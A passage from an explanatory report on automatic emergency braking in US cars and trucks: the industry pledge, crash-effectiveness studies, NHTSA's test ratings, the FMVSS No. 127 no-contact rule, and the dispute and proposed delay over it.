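The commitment had a loophole because heavier vehicles had no separate target and counted only toward each company's total. A company that builds a million vehicles a year, 40,000 of them heavy, could leave AEB off every heavy one and still reach 96 percent. In 2023, General Motors had AEB on 6 percent of its heavier vehicles and Ford on 78 percent, yet both already met the 2025 target.

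On December 2, 2026, IIHS announced in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* that the industry had reached the final goal. Only five of the 20 companies make vehicles in the heavier class for the US market. Stellantis was the last to qualify, with AEB on all of its heavier vehicles built in the year to August 2026. Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had also equipped all of theirs. IIHS gave no new percentages for Ford or General Motors.

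The companies kept their commitment, though the evidence is their own attestation that their systems met the test. Once a company reached the target, it no longer had to submit updates.

### How many crashes AEB prevents

The best recent measurements come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which NHTSA and carmakers pool their data. Its 2025 study, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes*, matched nine carmakers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police crash reports from 16 states.

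Comparing crash totals for cars with and without AEB would be misleading, because people may drive the two groups of cars different distances. PARTS instead counted how often cars hit the vehicle ahead (striking crashes) and how often another vehicle hit them from behind (struck crashes). AEB should reduce the first number and have little effect on the second, which serves as a rough measure of how much the cars are on the road:

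effectiveness = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with AEB) ÷ (striking ÷ struck, without AEB)

If cars with AEB have 40 striking crashes for every 100 struck crashes, and cars without it have 80, AEB's effectiveness is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 50 percent. PARTS also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

| Severity of the rear-end crash | Reduction with AEB | 95% confidence interval | Striking crashes by cars with AEB |
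| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All crashes | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% | 115,223 |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% | 8,375 |
| Serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% | 1,064 |

The systems also improved, with the reduction for all crashes rising from 45.5 percent in model years 2015–2017 to 51.6 percent in 2021–2023. The petitioners were wrong to predict that the pledge would stop the technology from improving, although the pledge gave carmakers no reason to exceed its minimum.

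If automatic braking makes a car more likely to be hit from behind, the method overstates AEB's benefit because it counts more struck crashes. MITRE (2025), the nonprofit that runs PARTS, investigated using mileage data, which allow a more direct comparison of crash rates. NHTSA's *PARTS* reports a 50 percent reduction with mileage data, compared with 48 percent with the crash-based method, so any such bias is probably small.

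Every PARTS decision needs the agreement of all participants, so a carmaker could block a study it disliked. An earlier study by the insurer-funded IIHS is therefore reassuring, because its results were almost the same. *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash rates for pickups, but few are equipped* reports that the study found 50 percent fewer rear-end crashes and 56 percent fewer with injuries.

A 41.8 percent reduction in serious and fatal crashes is hard to reconcile with a negligible effect on deaths unless the equipment was much better than the pledge required. Much of it was, since many of the systems fitted as standard earned a "superior" rating from IIHS, one level above the minimum (*Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target*, 2019). The NTSB may therefore have been right about the pledge's test but underestimated the systems that carmakers installed.

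PARTS has not shown how many lives AEB saves. When it analyzed fatal crashes separately, there were too few for a stable estimate, and it plans to try again with a national database of fatal crashes. Its estimates also combine crashes that AEB prevented with those it only made less severe. PARTS knew whether a car left the factory with AEB, but not whether the system was switched on.

### The crashes AEB still misses

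AEB is less effective when the vehicle ahead is a motorcycle or a large truck. In *Are front crash prevention systems less effective at preventing rear-end crashes*, Cicchino and Kidd (2024) compared more than 160,000 rear-end crashes by the type of vehicle struck. Front crash prevention systems reduced crashes into other passenger vehicles by 53 percent, into motorcycles by 41 percent, and into medium or heavy trucks by 38 percent, according to IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023).

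These weaknesses matter more for preventing deaths than for preventing crashes in general. Autobody News' *Automakers Improve Automatic Emergency Braking, But Gaps Remain* reports that rear-end crashes kill nearly 200 motorcyclists a year and that more than 400 people die in collisions with semitrailers.

Pedestrian detection, which the pledge did not require, has had a much smaller effect so far. PARTS found that it reduced injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 8.5 percent, with a confidence interval of 3.6 to 13.2 percent.

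PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) examined 495,253 striking crashes and found that cars with AEB made up a larger share than average of those on curves, on wintry surfaces and with older drivers. This comparison did not measure effectiveness directly, but the 2025 study had also found AEB less effective in all three situations.

Better sensors may help on curves, where the vehicle ahead is not straight in front of the car, but they can do less about snow. A car traveling at 25 mph needs 26 feet to stop on a dry road, but about 104 feet if the surface allows braking at only 0.2 g. To avoid the same crash, the system would have to start braking four times as far away.

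## Ratings and federal standards since 2015

The NTSB's 2015 plan for cars relied on government ratings to get carmakers to keep improving AEB after they had installed it. Carmakers installed it, but NHTSA was slow to change its ratings. All three recommendations on NCAP (H-15-4, H-15-6 and H-15-7) had the status "Open, Unacceptable Response" in August 2023. The NTSB's *Related and Supported Technologies* reports that NHTSA had still not expanded NCAP as of July 2024. Congress, meanwhile, had ordered a binding AEB standard for cars, which the NTSB had not requested in 2015.

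### Check marks instead of stars

Since the 2018 model year, NHTSA has put a check mark on its website beside cars whose AEB passes its tests. In December 2024, it announced much harder tests in its *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024). A car approaches a target that is stationary, moving at 12 mph or braking. In one series, the car must avoid the target by itself at speeds of up to 50 mph. In the other, a robot presses the brake pedal one second after the warning, and speeds go up to 62 mph.

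The two series together have 36 test conditions, including checks for braking when there is no danger, and the car gets one attempt at each. If it touches the target once, it fails. A car with a 95 percent chance of passing each test would have a 16 percent chance of passing all 36, if the results were independent.

These tests cover most of what the NTSB recommended in H-15-4. The car approaches a stationary target at up to 62 mph, compared with 25 mph in the pledge's test, and a slow-moving target at up to 50 mph.

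The other two recommendations have made much less progress. In H-15-6, the NTSB recommended a scale, but the result is still pass or fail. In April 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, complained to NHTSA that this kept buyers from distinguishing between levels of performance and gave carmakers little incentive to make small improvements.

In its *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025), NHTSA agreed that a comparative rating would be useful but defended the check marks. The share of vehicles with a collision warning that met its criteria rose from about 6 percent in 2011 to 92 percent in 2023. For crash imminent braking, the share rose from less than 5 percent in 2017 to more than 80 percent of 2023 models. The check marks may have helped, but the 20 carmakers were also fitting AEB under their pledge during the same years. Check marks are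 also of little use for choosing between cars when four in five pass.

The Alliance had also asked for at least a year's delay because carmakers needed time to redesign vehicles and obtain test equipment. NHTSA postponed the new tests from the 2026 model year to 2027. In the meantime, it gave check marks to 2026 models whose makers attested that they passed.

NHTSA's information for 2027 models includes AEB and pedestrian AEB, according to the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, but lists them separately from the crash ratings. The star ratings still cover only crash protection and rollover resistance, as they did in 2015.

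AEB ratings do not appear on the Monroney label either, although a 2015 transportation law requires NHTSA to put crash avoidance information there. Nine years later, NHTSA described its new tests as an "initial step" toward obeying that law. NHTSA's *NCAP Roadmap* includes a future rule on the label. According to *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), a summary from the regulation-tracking service PolicyRisk, the agency proposed in August 2026 to delay the crash avoidance rating by another year and the revised label by two years.

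### What the federal standard requires

The infrastructure law of November 2021 directed the Department of Transportation to require collision warning and AEB on all new passenger vehicles and to set minimum performance standards for them. NHTSA proposed a rule in 2023 and issued it in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127. It applies to vehicles with a gross vehicle weight rating of up to 10,000 pounds. NHTSA (2024) groups the requirements under four headings:

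- **Equipment.** When a collision is imminent, the vehicle must alert the driver with a sound and a visual signal, and brake automatically. Both functions must work between 6 and 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and between 6 and 45 mph for a pedestrian.
- **Track tests.** The vehicle must not touch a vehicle ahead at test speeds of up to 62 mph. It must also avoid pedestrian dummies, in both daylight and darkness.
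- **False braking.** The vehicle must pass two tests in which it should not brake hard.
- **Faults.** The vehicle must detect a malfunction, including a blocked sensor, and alert the driver. The NTSB supported this requirement because it had investigated a crash in Pennsylvania involving a vehicle whose system had not worked for six months.

The system must brake between 62 and 90 mph, but NHTSA does not test whether it avoids the crash at those speeds. The agency limited the test speeds partly because of the size of test tracks and the danger of faster tests.

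NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). The 360 lives are about a third of the 1,100 a year implied by the NTSB's 2015 estimate, probably in part because the standard does not cover heavy trucks. Most new cars also had some form of AEB by 2024, which left fewer deaths for a standard to prevent.

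### The argument over contact

In June 2024, the Alliance asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. Toyota, Volkswagen and the small sports car maker Glickenhaus also filed petitions. The carmakers objected mainly to the "no contact" requirement. They wanted the standard to allow contact at up to 6.2 mph and to let a vehicle pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven. They also wanted permission to install an off switch for AEB. NHTSA rejected all three requests that November and made only minor changes to the rule.

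The requirement is hard to meet because a faster car has to start braking earlier. When it approaches a stationary vehicle, the latest it can start and still stop in time is:

time to collision = speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The table assumes instant braking at 0.8 g. The last column gives the speed at impact if the system reacts 0.15 seconds too late.

| Initial speed | Distance needed | Latest time to start braking | Impact speed if 0.15 seconds late |
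| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 mph | 26 feet | 0.7 seconds before impact | 11 mph |
| 43.5 mph | 79 feet | 1.2 seconds before impact | 15 mph |
| 62 mph | 161 feet | 1.8 seconds before impact | 18 mph |

To avoid a crash, an automatic emergency braking system must start braking more than a second earlier at 62 mph than at 25 mph. In that second the driver might steer into another lane, or the vehicle ahead might turn off the road. A system that brakes early enough to avoid every crash is therefore more likely to brake unnecessarily.

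Small timing errors also matter a great deal. The Alliance cited NHTSA tests of three vehicles, run at only 10 to 25 mph, in which the timing of automatic braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. A manufacturer can allow for this by making the system brake slightly earlier, but that causes more false alarms.

The 6.2 mph allowance would have made little difference at high speed. A car that brakes from 62 mph and hits at 6.2 mph has started braking only about 0.02 seconds too late. Extra attempts would have helped carmakers more, although a driver about to hit a stopped car gets only one. A car that avoids contact in 95 percent of runs has a 99.6 percent chance of avoiding it in at least five runs out of seven.

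The carmakers also objected to a test in which two vehicles travel at 50 mph, as little as 39 feet apart, and the one in front brakes. In the NCAP version, the lead vehicle brakes at up to 0.5 g. The car behind then has a little over 1.3 seconds to detect this and reach 0.8 g of braking. The test is demanding, though following that closely is fairly common.

The other main dispute was whether existing technology could meet the standard. Only one of the 2023 models that NHTSA tested avoided the vehicle ahead in every scenario and at every speed, and the Alliance pointed out that it still failed some runs of the hardest test. NHTSA replied that the vehicle cost less than the market average and that its maker had not designed it to meet the standard. It also cited IIHS tests against a stationary vehicle at 43.5 mph, in which the share of vehicles that avoided the target in every run rose from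 10 percent for 2023 models to 56 percent for 2024 models.

The IIHS result is encouraging but far from proof, because a car has twice as much kinetic energy at 62 mph as at 43.5. NHTSA's legal argument was stronger. The 1966 law allows it to issue standards that force manufacturers to develop new technology, so it had to show that carmakers could meet every requirement by 2029, not that an existing car already did.

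The NTSB had supported the no-contact requirement in its August 2023 comments. It recognized the risk of false braking, particularly at high speeds, and encouraged NHTSA to study the consequences further before completing the rule. The proposal gave carmakers three years to comply and a fourth for the most difficult pedestrian tests. Despite this risk, the NTSB asked for less time because some carmakers might be able to comply immediately. When NHTSA announced the proposal, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, had called it a "major leap forward" but its deadlines "much too long" in a statement (NTSB 2023). NHTSA instead extended the period to more than five years in the final rule.

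### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation sued in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, on January 17, 2025, asking it to strike down the rule. The association said in *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) that it supported the widest possible use of AEB but considered the standard unworkable. Its president, John Bozzella, had recommended the European approach, under which automatic braking may reduce the severity of a collision instead of avoiding it.

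Three days after the lawsuit, the new Trump administration ordered agencies to review recent rules. The Department of Transportation asked the court to pause the case during its review. The Alliance did not object, and the court agreed at the end of February 2025. In March 2026, the department told the court it was preparing a proposal to give carmakers two more years, as Harris and colleagues reported.

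NHTSA announced that proposal on November 24, 2026. It would move the main deadline from September 1, 2029, to September 1, 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* is misleading because the agency has only proposed the extension. The public can comment for 60 days after the proposal is published in the Federal Register, and the 2029 deadline stands unless a final rule changes it.

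NHTSA mainly cited preliminary NCAP tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". The announcement did not report how many cars failed or by how much, which matters because a car that hits the target at 3 mph needs a small adjustment, while one that never detects it may need new sensors. The 2025 models went on sale about five years before the original deadline, and NHTSA had argued in 2024 that the standard could be practicable even if current cars did not pass.

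Some older evidence suggests that production systems could cope with darkness. In March 2018, an automated Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had disabled the AEB that Volvo had built into the car. Volvo's simulations later indicated that its system would have avoided the collision or greatly reduced the impact speed, and the British organization Thatcham Research got the same result on a test track. But the road had street lighting, and greatly reducing the impact speed without preventing the collision would not be enough to pass the federal test.

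Safety groups objected to the proposal immediately. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary, noting that carmakers had already received more than five years and that 90 percent of new cars had some form of AEB. The 90 percent figure does not rebut NHTSA's argument, since a system that meets the pledge may fall far short of being able to stop a car from 62 mph. The group also found it odd that the department was speeding up deployment of autonomous vehicles, which depend on automatic braking, while delaying AEB in ordinary cars.

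NHTSA estimates that the standard would save 360 lives a year once every vehicle on the road met it. At that rate, delaying the whole changeover by two years would eventually result in about 720 more deaths. The number would be lower if carmakers improved their systems before the deadline, or if the extra time prevented crashes caused by false braking.

Data on false braking would help settle the matter, and NHTSA is asking for it. In 2023 the NTSB urged the agency to require vehicles to record when their warning and braking systems activate, but FMVSS No. 127 does not include this requirement.

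The listed changes would leave the no-contact requirement in place, although NHTSA is also seeking comments on whether the standard is practicable. Congress could set the deadline itself through a House bill, the *Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026*, which would require compliance no later than September 1, 2029.

### Hazards outside the tests

A car could meet the standard and still fail to brake for some common hazards. The NTSB illustrated this in its 2023 comments with two California crashes from 2018. In both, the driver was using a partial automation system, which steers and controls speed but needs constant supervision.

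In Culver City, a car following slow traffic accelerated after the vehicle ahead changed lanes, and it struck a fire truck at 31 mph. Nobody was hurt. The truck was parked at an angle across the shoulder and part of the highway. AEB did not activate, and the collision warning came half a second before impact, when the car was about 23 feet away. The car needed about 40 feet to stop at 0.8 g, so the driver could not have stopped in time even by reacting instantly.

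In Mountain View, a car traveling at about 60 to 65 mph entered the triangular area between a highway and an exit lane. It hit a damaged crash attenuator (a device that cushions impacts) and the concrete barrier behind it. The driver died. The car gave no collision warning and did not brake automatically.

Both crashes happened in daylight and clear weather. The tests NHTSA proposed in 2023 used a target shaped like a compact car, and the final standard defines the lead vehicle as one in the same lane, facing the same direction. Neither an angled fire truck nor a concrete barrier fits that definition. The NTSB asked NHTSA to test such hazards, or at least examine manufacturers' technical documents to check that their systems could handle them. It made the same request for bicycles and motorcycles.

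Adding more hazards to the tests would probably make false braking harder to avoid. Highways have many barriers and signs close to the traffic lane, and a system that brakes readily for a barrier may also brake when the road curves past one.

The NTSB also favors radio links that let vehicles exchange information with each other and with roadside equipment. A fire truck could broadcast its position to drivers who cannot yet see it. Autotalks, which makes this technology, petitioned NHTSA to include it in the standard, but the agency refused in November 2024.

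IIHS, a private organization, introduced a new front crash prevention test in 2024, with higher speeds and targets that represent a motorcycle and a semitrailer as well as a car.

### Trucks and buses

The NTSB has repeated H-15-5, its request to complete performance standards for commercial vehicles, many more times than its requests about cars. The list attached to the board's original letter, NTSB (2015), names the seven crashes.

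| Crash | Date | NTSB report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work zone crash, Cranbury, New Jersey | June 2014 | August 2015 |
| Motorcoach and crash attenuator, San Jose, California | January 2016 | March 2017 |
| Motorcoach and truck, Palm Springs, California | October 2016 | November 2017 |
| Multivehicle crash, Mount Pleasant Township, Pennsylvania | January 2020 | March 2022 |
| Milk tanker and stopped traffic, Phoenix, Arizona | June 2021 | April 2023 |
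| Truck and medium-size bus, Williamsburg, Virginia | December 2022 | August 2024 |
| Multivehicle collision and fire, Etna, Ohio | November 2023 | September 2025 |

The San Jose crash closely resembles the one in Mountain View in that both vehicles hit a crash attenuator beside an exit on US Highway 101. A standard that tested trucks and buses only against a car-shaped target might not have addressed the San Jose crash.

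NHTSA proposed requiring AEB on heavy vehicles in 2023, eight years after H-15-5. The NTSB repeated H-15-5 in its Etna report in September 2025, which implies that the work was still incomplete.
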